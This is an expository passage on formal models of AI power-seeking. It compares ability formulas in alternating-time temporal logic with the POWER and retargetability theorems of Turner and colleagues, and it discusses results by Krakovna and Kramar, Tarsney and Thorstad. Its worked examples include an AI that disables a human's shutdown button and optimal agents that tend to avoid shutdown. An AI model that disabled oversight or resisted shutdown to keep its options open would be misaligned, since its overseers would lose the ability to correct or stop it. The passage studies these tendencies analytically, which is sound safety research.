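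This kind of gain depends on counting the deadline from the present. If the storeroom closes at noon and the state includes the time of day, the target becomes F (storeroom ∧ before_noon), which again has the form F p, so taking the key adds nothing. Deadlines counted from the present suit an agent that does not yet know what it will have to do. For example, a robot that may have to fetch something from any of ten rooms at one step's notice is better off already holding all ten keys.

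Another exception is a goal of keeping something true from now on. In version B of the button model, where the sabotage takes effect before the stop signal, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G dead is false at *on*, because the button still works there, but true at *dead*. The AI therefore gains the target G dead by disabling the button, but only because G includes the present state. If the target is instead "dead from some time on", FG dead, the AI can already force it at *on*. ATL does not allow FG directly after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, but its extension ATL* allows any temporal formula there. Alur and colleagues prove that the time needed to check ATL* formulas can grow doubly exponentially with formula length, though it stays polynomial in the size of the model when formula length is bounded.

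Goals of the form F p also allow a gain if the human decides which options the agent receives. Suppose an AI system can request an account, and in the same round the human chooses whether a request will bring the mail account or the payment account. The AI can send a message with the mail account and buy something with the payment account. Before the request, it can force neither F sent nor F bought, since the human may provide the other account. Afterward, it can force exactly one of them. The number of goals it can force rises from 0 to 1, and the gain formula is true. If each account let the AI force five such goals, the number would rise from 0 to 5.

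The law still holds in this example. The AI could force F (sent ∨ bought) from the start, but that is weaker than either target alone. In general, if a target F p is new in one of the states the human may choose, it must be missing from the option set in at least one of the others.

All this assumes that the human has to hand something over. In the railway model of Alur and colleagues, a train outside the crossing cannot force F in_gate, because the controller may refuse every request. Once the controller grants a request, the train can enter at the next step, so the grant gives it a new option. But the gain formula is false for the train, because the train can force a request but not a grant. Replacing ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F in the gain formula with ⟨⟨a,h⟩⟩F makes the formula true when the agent could gain options with the human's help. Much of what an AI system might gain in practice fits this description.

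Assumptions about the human's conduct can move an option from this group into the set the agent already has. Alur and colleagues add the condition that a controller who faces infinitely many requests grants infinitely many of them. The train can then guarantee entry by asking again after every refusal, so F in_gate is in its option set before its first request. A weaker condition, under which the controller must act only if a request stays pending without interruption, does not add the option, because each refusal clears the request and the controller can keep refusing forever.

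### Outcomes that merely happen to the agent

Version A of the button model, where the stop signal takes effect first, shows a defect in the count. With F dead and F off as the target family, the AI at *on* can, as before, force "one or the other" by disabling the button, but it cannot force either target individually. One of the two targets is already true in each resulting state, so the count rises from 0 to 1 either way. The gain formula is therefore true, even though one way for the AI to "gain an option" is for the human to shut it down.

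Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, supplies a distinction that repairs this. For any proposition φ, a group of agents is in one of four positions:

| Can force φ? | Can force ¬φ? | Wang's term |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | full control |
| yes | no | positive determination |
| no | yes | adverse determination |
| no | no | full inability |

Wang defines these for the next step only. For longer plays, full control of a target F p becomes ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬p, which means that the agent can bring p about and can also make sure that p never happens. Alur and colleagues use the same pattern to express that the railway controller decides whether to give a grant. If the count includes only targets under the agent's full control, it stays at 0 throughout version A, because the AI can do nothing once it has been shut down.

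Wang also thinks that a sandbox for an AI system may have to leave it with full inability over critical safety variables. A system that cannot force a breach but can guarantee that none occurs might use that ability as leverage. Counting only full control misses this power, so a modeller worried about bargaining would also have to track one-sided abilities.

### Comparing what two moves leave open

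For most goals of interest, then, an agent cannot enlarge its set of options unless someone else's choice adds to it. But it can lose options, and some moves close off more than others. Thorstad likewise describes the power-seeking theorems as an attempt to show that most reward functions favour keeping options open. It therefore seems better to define option-seeking by comparing the options that two moves leave open than by looking for an increase in options.

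A move *leaves a target open* if, whatever the other agents do, the agent can still force the target from the resulting state. If p is not yet true, the fixed-point definition of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p implies that the agent can force the target F p now exactly when at least one of its moves leaves that target open. Each move therefore preserves part of the current option set, and at least one move leaves each target in the set open, except perhaps targets that are already true.

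Suppose a robot that cannot turn back is at a fork. The left path leads only to room A, and the right path leads to a hall from which the robot can enter B, C or D. At the fork, its option set contains all four rooms. The set shrinks to one room if the robot goes left and to three if it goes right, so going right keeps more options but gains none.

Shutdown avoidance fits the same scheme, with G ¬off (the agent is never switched off) as the target. In version B, the agent can guarantee this target after disabling the button, but not after working, because the human may press the button. In version A, the agent cannot guarantee it after either move.

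Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also defines power by comparing choices, in decision trees that contain chance events but no opponent. The agent's options are lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes. On the simplest definition, one choice gives more power than another if it makes available every lottery that the other does, and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to take the more powerful choice, because that choice always keeps the best lottery available under the other and, for some goals, adds a better one.

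This also suggests that an agent has at least as many options if it survives as if it is destroyed. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that follows if it does nothing. With a little idealization, a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing.

As Tarsney acknowledges, inclusion can rank few real choices, because nearly every choice closes off something that its alternatives leave open. At the fork, only the left path leads to A, so inclusion does not rank the two paths. Counting favours the right path, three outcomes to one. It corresponds to another of Tarsney's definitions, which compares sets of available outcomes by whether one would include the other after relabelling. Tarsney's result is weaker for that definition, because an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the side with more power, but not always more likely. A count also depends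 on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. If A is a suite of four rooms and the target family lists each of them, the count favours the left path, four to three.

When the human's reply matters, a modeller can list the outcomes that a move guarantees the AI will be able to force, or count how many it will be able to force whatever the human replies. In the example with the accounts, asking puts neither F sent nor F bought on the list, since the human can rule out either one, but it guarantees that the AI will be able to force one of them. A move can therefore have an empty list and still guarantee a positive number. A modeller who cares about particular dangerous outcomes needs the list, and one who cares about general influence may prefer the number.

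### Naming the move

ATL cannot express these comparisons directly, because its formulas do not mention actions: nothing in ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p identifies the action that guarantees p.

One remedy is to record the agent's last action in the state. The modeller splits each state into copies, one for each action that can lead to it, and adds propositions such as did_work and did_disable. The agents' actions and the transitions otherwise stay the same, so the old formulas keep their truth values. In the enlarged button model, the formula

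⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X (did_disable → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬off) ∧ ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X (did_work → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬off)

is true at *on* when disabling the button leaves "stay on forever" open and working does not. It is true in version B and false in version A. To compare numbers, a modeller can replace ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬off by "count ≥ k" in both places. If the result is true for some k, disabling guarantees more options than working does.

There is ample precedent for this. Guelev (2020), in *Reasoning about Temporary Coalitions and LTL-definable Ordered Objectives*, treats using propositions to denote decisions and strategies as established practice, and Ågotnes, in *Action and Knowledge in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, investigates how ATL can express properties of agents' actions. Alur and colleagues store the previous state inside the current one to check whether a controller has kept to conditions like the one about grants. The previous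 state is not enough for comparing moves, because in version A, work and disable both lead from *on* to *off* if the human presses. Distinguishing them requires a record of the action itself.

The other remedy is to use a stronger language, such as strategy logic, which has variables for strategies, so a formula can introduce a strategy and refer to it several times. Alur and colleagues took a step in this direction with *game logic*, which separates the choice of a strategy from the claim about its outcomes. Game logic can express that the agent has a single strategy under which p could hold forever and q could hold forever, depending on what the others do. They show that no ATL* formula is equivalent to this. A strategy variable still does not identify a particular action such as disable, so recording the action is simpler for a question about one specific move.

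### Effectivity functions and the sets behind an option

An option set resembles a standard object in logic called an *effectivity function*. Pauly, who introduced Coalition Logic, used this function to describe each group's abilities at a state. It lists every set of states into which the group can force the next state, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is true exactly when the set of states where p holds is on a's list. For targets of the form X p, the option set is therefore the part of a's effectivity function that corresponds to the target family.

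Counting every set an agent can force is a poor substitute for choosing a target family. An agent that can force the next state into a set can also force it into every larger set that contains it, and these weaker guarantees dominate the count. In a model with ten states, an agent whose only action leads to one fixed state can force 512 sets, namely all those that contain that state. An agent with complete control, which can pick any of the ten states, can force 1,023, only about twice as many.

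Pauly also gave a theorem stating which effectivity functions can arise from games. *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (2017) points out that the theorem needs a correction, because some functions that meet Pauly's conditions do not arise from any game. The counterexample requires infinitely many states, so it does not affect the finite models here.

In 2026 several papers replaced these lists with more exact ones. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) defines a group's *alpha power* as any set of states that the group can force the next state to be in, and its *actual power* as the exact set of next states that remain possible once the group has fixed its action. In the paper's example, two robots control a warehouse gate. Robot a can open it, close it, or delegate the decision to robot b. Delegation works in one scenario,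 but in the other it is broken and the gate closes.

| | Delegation works | Delegation is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha powers of a | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} |
| Actual powers of a | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed} |

When delegation is broken, the robot no longer has any action that leaves the outcome to b. The set {open, closed} is still an alpha power, but only because closing the gate guarantees that the gate will be "open or closed". Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) note in *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames* that alpha powers can be worked out from actual powers, but not the other way round.

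Comparing moves requires actual powers, because the targets a move leaves open are those the agent can force from every state in the exact set that may follow it. Including states that cannot follow the move could wrongly rule out some targets. An agent that can hand over a decision may also have the same alpha powers as one that cannot, so alpha powers don't capture the moves that matter for a system meant to defer to people.

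*Inquisitive Action Logic* (Ciardelli, 2026) proves that, with at least two agents, three conditions on the actual powers of individual agents are enough for a game with those powers to exist. Each agent has at least one set, every agent's sets together cover the same states, and any selection of one set per agent has a state in common. The last condition rules out a design in which the human has an action that leaves only *off* possible and the AI has one that leaves only *dead* possible. Groups are harder to characterize because they can overlap. Chen and colleagues found a three-agent counterexample to the obvious extension of their two-agent conditions, and *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) gives conditions that work for any finite number of agents.

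Ciardelli's logic, which covers a single step, can also express that an agent can force one thing without precluding another. The agent's alpha powers don't determine whether this is so. At *on* in both versions of the button model, the AI can force the button to keep working without precluding *off*, because the action *work* leaves exactly *on* and *off* possible.

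## What do the theorems about optimal policies and power prove?

An option set lists what an agent can force regardless of its goals, but the best-known theorems about power-seeking start from goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) fix an environment and consider every goal an agent could have in it. They prove that if the environment has certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most of these goals. Thorstad notes that most later theorems of this kind build on their model.

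### The model and an example

The environments are Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has finitely many states and one agent, and the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. Anyone else, such as a human with a shutdown button, can appear only as part of these fixed probabilities.

A *reward function* represents a goal by assigning each state a number, which the agent receives as reward at every step it spends there. With a *discount rate* γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its size, so at γ = 1/2 a reward two steps ahead counts for a quarter of its size. An agent with γ near 1 is patient. A policy in this model picks one action for each state, and an *optimal policy* achieves the highest expected total discounted reward from every state.

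The running example of Turner and colleagues has eight states. From the start state, the agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, and it can never return to it.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| start | left door, right door, shutdown |
| left door | upper left, lower left |
| lower left | lower left, upper left |
| upper left | lower left |
| right door | upper right, lower right |
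| lower right | lower right, upper right |
| upper right | upper right, lower right |
| shutdown | shutdown |

The rooms differ in one respect: the agent can stay in the upper right state but not in the upper left one.

From a given state, each policy produces a *visit distribution*, the expected number of visits to each state, where a visit t steps ahead counts as γ^t. The policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its state's reward. The set of visit distributions available from a state is therefore this theory's counterpart of an option set. Shutdown has one distribution, since the agent can only remain there. Lower left has two (stay, or alternate with upper left), and lower right has three (stay, alternate, or move up and stay).

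### How POWER is calculated

Let V*(s, γ) be the value of an optimal policy from state s for reward function R, and let D be a probability distribution over reward functions. Turner and colleagues define

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The average of V* measures how well the agent can do across many goals. The definition of POWER subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, from this average because the agent has no control over it. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). This sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the definition also multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ to make the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future rewards, on the same scale as a single reward.

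Suppose D draws the reward of each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

- At shutdown the agent receives the same random reward forever, so POWER is 1/2.
- At lower right the agent can move to the better of two states and stay there. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.
- At lower left the agent can have the better of the two states at the first step, which averages 2/3. At the second step it is in lower left whichever choice it made, which averages 1/2. The pattern then repeats, with the second step counting γ times as much as the first, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

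The value for lower left is 7/12 at γ = 1, between the other two values. It rises to 2/3 as γ approaches 0, because an agent that cares only about the next step loses nothing by having to come back down.

Moves that a patient agent can undo change its POWER little. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the width of the reward range. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. If the robot in the corridor can hang the key back on its hook, taking the key adds almost nothing to its POWER and nothing to the list of places it can eventually reach.

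These figures depend on D. If D puts all its probability on the reward function that gives 1 at shutdown and 0 elsewhere, shutdown has POWER 1, the highest possible. A general claim that shutdown gives an agent little power therefore needs some way of counting across reward functions.

### Counting permutations

Turner and colleagues count by taking a reward function and considering every permutation of its values across the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible assignments.

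| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Survival is best in four cases and death in two. This holds for any three different numbers, so nobody has to decide which are realistic.

The formal definition applies this to distributions over reward functions, with a single reward function as a special case. One state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" distributions if, for every distribution, at least as many of its permutations give the first state strictly more POWER than the second as give it strictly less. Ties do not count, and an even split satisfies the definition, so "most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech. If D draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution, permuting D does not change it,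 so the first state must have at least as much POWER as the second under D itself.

### Why the larger option set wins the count

Swapping the two doors with each other, and likewise the two lower states and the two upper states, turns the two visit distributions available from lower left into two of the three available from lower right. In the terms of Turner and colleagues, the larger set *contains a copy* of the smaller one.

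Suppose a reward function R makes lower left more valuable than lower right, and let R′ be the reward function after the swap. Then:

1. Under R′, lower right is worth at least as much as lower left was under R, because the agent can carry out the mirror image of its best plan.
2. Under R, lower left was worth more than lower right, by assumption.
3. Under R, lower right was worth at least as much as lower left is under R′, again because the agent could mirror any plan.

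So R′ makes lower right more valuable than lower left. The swap turns every reward function that favours lower left into one that favours lower right, and it never turns two different functions into the same one, since repeating the swap restores the original. Therefore, at least as many of the counted reward functions favour lower right as favour lower left. For example, a reward function that gives 1 in both states of the left room and 0 elsewhere makes lower left worth 1/(1 − γ) and lower right worth 0, and the swap reverses these values.

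The argument doesn't work in the other direction. A reward function that assigns 1 to the two upper states and 0 elsewhere favours lower right, because the agent can go up and stay up only there. The swap doesn't change this reward function, so the function has no partner that favours lower left.

Proposition 6.6 of Turner and colleagues generalizes the example, using averages over D instead of single values. A visit distribution is *non-dominated* if it is the only best one for some reward function and discount rate. Suppose the visit distributions from state s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones from state s′, made by a relabelling that consists of swaps, as in the example. Then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions D, at every discount rate γ. If s also has a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copy, the reverse claim is false for γ strictly between 0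 and 1.

The proposition compares states only in pairs. In the example, lower right ranks above lower left for most distributions, and lower left ranks above shutdown for most, but these may be different majorities. The three states may therefore not rank in that order for most distributions.

Proposition 6.9 makes the same comparison for two actions in one state. Suppose the visit distributions that begin with action a contain a copy of those that begin with action a′. If the agent cannot return to its current state after a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions. If the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking a, a′ or an equivalent action now, then a is optimal at least as often as a′ for most distributions over reward functions. Both conditions hold at the start of the example. Going right allows six visit distributions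 and going left allows four, so going right is at least as good a choice for most reward functions.

The proposition does not cover the choice between a room and shutdown. An agent that shuts down stays in one state from the next step onward, while an agent that enters a room is first at the door for one step, so neither room contains a copy of the shutdown option. A count refutes Thorstad's claim that most reward functions favour going left over shutting down at any discount rate. Let a reward function assign 0 to one state and 1 to the other seven, and let γ be strictly between 0 and 1. It has eight permutations, one for each position of the zero.

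- With the zero at shutdown, going left is optimal and shutting down is not.
- With the zero at the left door or at lower left, shutting down is optimal and going left is not. (From upper left, the agent must go back through lower left.)
- With the zero in any of the other five states, both are optimal.

Shutting down is favored two to one. To get a general result about shutdown, Turner and colleagues consider agents for which a step at the door does not matter.

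### Shutdown avoidance when only the long run counts

An *average-optimal* policy maximizes the average reward per step over an unlimited future, so passing through a door doesn't lower the average. The average depends on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, which Turner and colleagues call a *recurrent state distribution*. Six of these are available from the start: the agent can remain shut down, stay in lower left, lower right or upper right, or alternate between states within either room.

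Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of such long-run distributions, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. It also requires that no other non-dominated long-run distribution share a state with the distributions in these two sets. Under these conditions, for most distributions over reward functions, an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller.

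Corollary 6.14 applies this to single states in which an agent can stay. If the agent can guarantee reaching and staying in each of at least two such states, then for any one of them, under most distributions, ending up elsewhere is average-optimal at least as often as ending up there. If there are three or more such states, the reverse claim is false.

An MDP often represents shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave. By the corollary, average-optimal policies tend to end up somewhere else, so they must tend not to enter the shutdown state at all. This inference does not work for a state the agent can leave. A robot that can idle in the middle of a room will tend not to stay in that spot forever, but it may well pass through.

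In the example, the agent can stay in four states, one of which is shutdown. With independent uniform rewards, shutting down is average-optimal for about 24% of reward functions, by direct calculation. The figure would be exactly 25% if the agent could only choose among those four states, but it can also alternate in the left room, which lowers the figure slightly. In a game such as Pac-Man, where staying alive gives access to thousands of final outcomes, immediate death is best for a far smaller share of reward functions.

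The derivation assumes that the agent has a policy that avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues state this condition when they conclude that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". The result also covers only long-run average reward. POWER is continuous in γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so for γ close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for optimal actions to future work.

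An action that leads to a state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one counterexample, with uniform rewards and γ = 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. POWER averages how much reward the agent can get, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is best. An action that is much better for a few goals and slightly worse for many can therefore lead to more POWER but be optimal less often.

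### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely find the best policy, so POWER can include abilities they could never use. Turner and colleagues point out that one of the reader's possible policies is to choose the winning lottery ticket. In an appendix, they replace the optimal policy in the definition with the best one the agent knows. Their example has five final states, and the agent can reach each of two of them only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that has found the three easy states has 3/4, and one that knows the whole environment has 5/6.

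Turner and Tadepalli drop optimality from the theorems as well. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter that makes it favour A into one that makes it favour B. It is n-fold retargetable if n permutations do this and never produce the same parameter twice. A counting argument like the one about partners then shows that, among the permutations of any parameter, at least n times as many lead to B as to A. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes this as a lower bound on the strength of the tendency, which grows with the power at stake. The earlier theorems established only that the larger set is favoured at least as often as the smaller one.

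Many procedures are retargetable, including one that picks an outcome at random and one that learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward, but a procedure that always takes the same action is not. Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple. After 1,000 steps, far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room than if it has stayed. For a procedure that picks the best final screen, n is the ratio of these two numbers of screens, rounded down. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never leaves the first room whatever the rewards, so it can't be retargeted to leave. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable, and speculate that once algorithms are capable enough, training will produce agents that seek power for most reward functions.

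The conclusion depends on whether the parameter assigns numbers to final outcomes or to first moves. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and dies unless it goes down. If the numbers attach to final outcomes, most permutations favour going down, because survival leads to more outcomes. If they attach to first moves, four out of five permutations favour another move, and the player dies. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over immediate actions less worrying but also less useful in practice.

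In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training gives an agent a reward function drawn uniformly from all those that would make its behaviour in training optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour during training equally well.

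They then place the agent in a new state from which it cannot reach any state it saw in training, and where one action shuts it down. Rewards are never negative, and the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in the model of Turner and colleagues it collects that reward at every step forever. Suppose shutdown is optimal. Then it must have a higher reward than any state the agent could visit repeatedly, since otherwise repeated visits would be worth more. If the rewards for shutdown and one such state are swapped, the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly, and shutdown is no longer optimal. The swap affects only states outside training, so the new reward function fits the training data equally well. With n such states and a high enough discount rate, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions that fit the training data lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For nine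 states, that is 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions as topics for further work: that the agent learns a goal at all, that training selects it at random, that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are nonnegative, that the agent is patient, and that the new situation is entirely separate from training. The percentage depends heavily on the random selection, because a training process that favoured some compatible goals over others could produce a very different one.

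### Equal weights, full information and a single agent

Turner and colleagues face the same difficulty, since their definition of "most" gives every permutation equal weight. They acknowledge that some permutations are more likely than others in practice, because designers try to specify good reward functions, but add that it may be hard to find reward functions that do not reward harmful power-seeking. Starting from this difficulty, Thorstad objects that the same way of counting would favour a large but harmless "Dreamland" over everything else, and that we can learn little about an agent's conduct from permutations of its values.

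The theorems also assume that the agent always knows the current state, which is only partly observable in most real tasks. Irregular chance events can destroy the symmetry that Theorem 6.13 needs. Because the model has only one agent, it can't be used to prove that an agent with more POWER leaves humans with less, and extending POWER to several agents requires deciding how the others behave. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power.

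Some newer results do not use permutations. Tarsney, whose theorem compares sets of lotteries, argues that results with substantial assumptions about goals or environments can give only limited support to instrumental convergence. Tarsney expects such results to predict behaviour better where agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power, because definitions of power leave many ordinary choices unranked. Thorstad cites formal work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may favour keeping options open. However, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

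## Do ability formulas and the theorems pick out the same moves as power-seeking?

The eight-state example from Turner and colleagues can test whether option sets and POWER rank situations the same way. It has one agent and no chance events, so it is also a single-player concurrent game structure. No other player can interfere, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ψ is true at a state exactly when some play from that state makes ψ true.

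### Option counts for the eight-state example

One natural target family contains "visit x", written F x, for each of the eight states x. Another contains "reach x and stay there", written FG x. In a one-player game, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩FG x is equivalent to ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G x, which is an ordinary ATL formula. The table shows how many targets the agent can force, alongside its POWER for uniform rewards at γ = 1.

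| State | Reach and stay | Visit | Both families | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shutdown | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| lower left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7/12 |
| lower right | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2/3 |

The three states rank in the same order as under POWER only if the modeller counts both target families, places to stay and places to visit. Lower left ties with shutdown if the modeller counts only places to stay, because the agent cannot remain in upper left, and the two rooms tie if the modeller counts only places to visit. The ranking therefore depends on the target family, even though the environment is the same in every column.

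Counting both families doesn't always work either. In a corridor of ten states, where each state leads only to the next and the agent can never leave the last, the agent can force 11 targets from the entrance (ten visits and one stay), far more than at lower right. But it has no choices, and its POWER is 1/2, the same as at shutdown. Wang's notion of full control removes this error if we count only targets that the agent can both force and prevent. The corridor then scores 0, and shutdown, lower left and lower right score 0, 2 and 3.

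Timing causes another mismatch. Upper left and lower left have the same option set in both families, and at γ = 1 they have the same POWER. At γ = 1/2, however, POWER is 5/9 at upper left and 11/18 at lower left, because an agent in upper left has to use its next step to go down. The target family can capture this difference only if it includes formulas with deadlines, such as X x.

Option counts can also miss which combinations of targets an agent can reach. Turner and colleagues make this point about *empowerment*, a measure of control from information theory. In a deterministic environment, empowerment over n steps is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps, so it is a kind of option count. Suppose an agent first moves to A or B, and then moves permanently to C or D. In the first version of this environment, A leads only to C and B only to D. In the second,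 A and B each lead to both C and D. The agent can reach the same states at each step in either version, so empowerment and both option counts are equal. But only the second version allows A followed by D, which some reward functions favour. At γ = 1/2 and with uniform rewards, POWER is about 0.62 in the first version and 0.67 in the second. The formula for "A and later D", ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F (A ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F D), is true only in the second version.

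### What each approach compares

| | Ability formulas | Theorems about POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | The agent can force a target or it cannot | The best achievable reward, averaged over many reward functions |
| "More options" | One option set contains the other | One set of visit distributions contains a relabelled copy of the other |
| Use of numbers | None, unless the modeller counts targets | A count of permutations |
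| Conclusion | What is possible from a state | What optimal policies tend to do |

In lower left, the formula for "reach upper left and stay" is false, but the agent can still spend half its time in upper left by alternating, and so collect half of that state's reward. The averaging in POWER includes this partial success, which the formula leaves out. It accounts for the whole difference between lower left's POWER of 7/12 and the shutdown state's 1/2.

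Inclusion without relabelling can't rank the three states in the table, because their option sets have no target in common. The theorems can rank them because relabelling treats a place in the left room as interchangeable with a place in the right room. That is reasonable if nothing is known about the agent's goals, but it doesn't suit an inspector who wants to know whether a system can reach a particular bank account, because no other outcome is a substitute.

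Thorstad considers an agent that values shutdown at 3, the two inner states of the left room at 2, those of the right room at 1 and everything else at 0. This agent favours shutting down, but shutdown is the only average-optimal choice in about 19% of the permutations of its eight values. Thorstad objects that the agent maximizes its own values, not permutations of them. Ability formulas avoid this objection because their truth doesn't depend on what the agent wants, but for the same reason they can't be used to predict which option it will choose.

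The theorems support such a prediction only if reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, an assumption Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to a later version of their paper. The assumption is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and false in others.

The ability formulas and the theorems both pick out many harmless moves. Turner and colleagues describe a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase closes off options, so their results suggest that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately. If the target family includes "reach the door with the vase intact", walking around the vase also leaves the robot with a larger option set than breaking it would. Walking around the vase therefore preserves options in both senses, but it gives the robot no power over people.

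### Neither measure rises along a certain step

If an agent can force its way to a state, it can already force every eventual target that it could force from that state. POWER behaves the same way at γ = 1, where Turner and colleagues prove that it equals the best long-run average reward available from a state, averaged over reward functions.

Suppose an action always leads from s to s′. An agent at s can take that action and then follow the best plan from s′. The extra step doesn't change the long-run average reward, so the best average from s is at least as high as the best average from s′. This holds for every reward function, so it also holds for POWER under every distribution over reward functions, and we can prove this without counting permutations.

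In the eight-state example, every move from the start therefore loses something:

| | Targets in both families | POWER at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| at the start | 12 | 0.81 |
| after going right | 5 | 0.67 |
| after going left | 4 | 0.58 |
| after shutting down | 2 | 0.50 |

Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if the expected POWER after it is at least as high. This definition compares actions. If it required an increase in power, no action here would qualify. The ATL formula that compares disabling the button with working has the same structure. The definition and the formula both rank going right above going left, and going left above shutting down.

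Turner states as a proposition that staying put is maximally POWER-seeking when γ = 1. An agent that can remain where it is keeps all its POWER, and no other action can lead to more on average. In ATL, too, an agent that waits in a state can still force every eventual target it could force before. So by either standard, a robot that idles next to a key seeks at least as much power as one that picks up the key.

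When γ is below 1, a step whose outcome is certain can raise POWER. At γ = 1/2, going from upper left to lower left raises it from 5/9 to 11/18. This corresponds to the exception for deadlines in ATL, because in both cases the agent has only saved time. The gain is small for a patient agent. Turner and colleagues prove a lower bound which implies that, with uniform rewards, one such step can raise POWER by at most (1 − γ) × (POWER at s′ − 1/2). At γ = 0.99 that is less than 0.005.

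Ability formulas and POWER diverge when something outside the agent's control determines the result. When the AI system in the earlier example requests an account, the number of goals it can force rises from 0 to 1 whichever account it receives. If a coin toss rather than a human chooses the account, then by the same lower bound the agent's expected POWER at γ = 1 cannot rise. POWER before the request already includes the average benefit of whichever account arrives. An ability formula for a particular goal is false until the agent can guarantee that goal.

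### When the move with more POWER is a detour

A chain of three states reproduces the counterexample of Turner and colleagues, in which the action that leads to more POWER is optimal less often. The agent starts outside the chain and can enter it at the first or second state. In either, it can stay or move to the next state, but it can never leave the third. An agent at the first state can end up in any of the three, so its POWER for uniform rewards and γ = 1 is 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. An agent at the second state can end up in only two, so its POWER is 2/3.

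Each of the three states is equally likely to have the highest reward. If the first state has it, the agent should enter there and stay. If the second or third has it, entering at the first wastes a step, and a very patient agent still does slightly better by entering at the second. So entering at the first state is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

Entering at the first state leaves six targets open, while entering at the second leaves only four of those six. Entering at the first state is therefore the power-seeking move by ability formulas, as it is by POWER, but it is suboptimal for most reward functions.

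The mistake delays the agent by only one step. If only the long-run average reward counts, entering at the first state is optimal for every reward function, because the agent can still go anywhere from there, while entering at the second is optimal for two-thirds of them. The case is therefore compatible with Tarsney's theorem, which concerns lotteries over final outcomes, so a delay matters only if it changes the outcome. Preserving options is likely to be a good guide to optimal behaviour when it adds little delay, and a poor one when it takes the agent out of its way.

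### Dreamland and duplicated states

Both approaches depend on how finely the model divides up outcomes, and Thorstad bases an objection on this. Suppose the shutdown state is replaced with *Dreamland*, a network of states that the agent can never leave, but in which it can get from any state to any other in one step. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem that favours the right room over the left then favours Dreamland over both.

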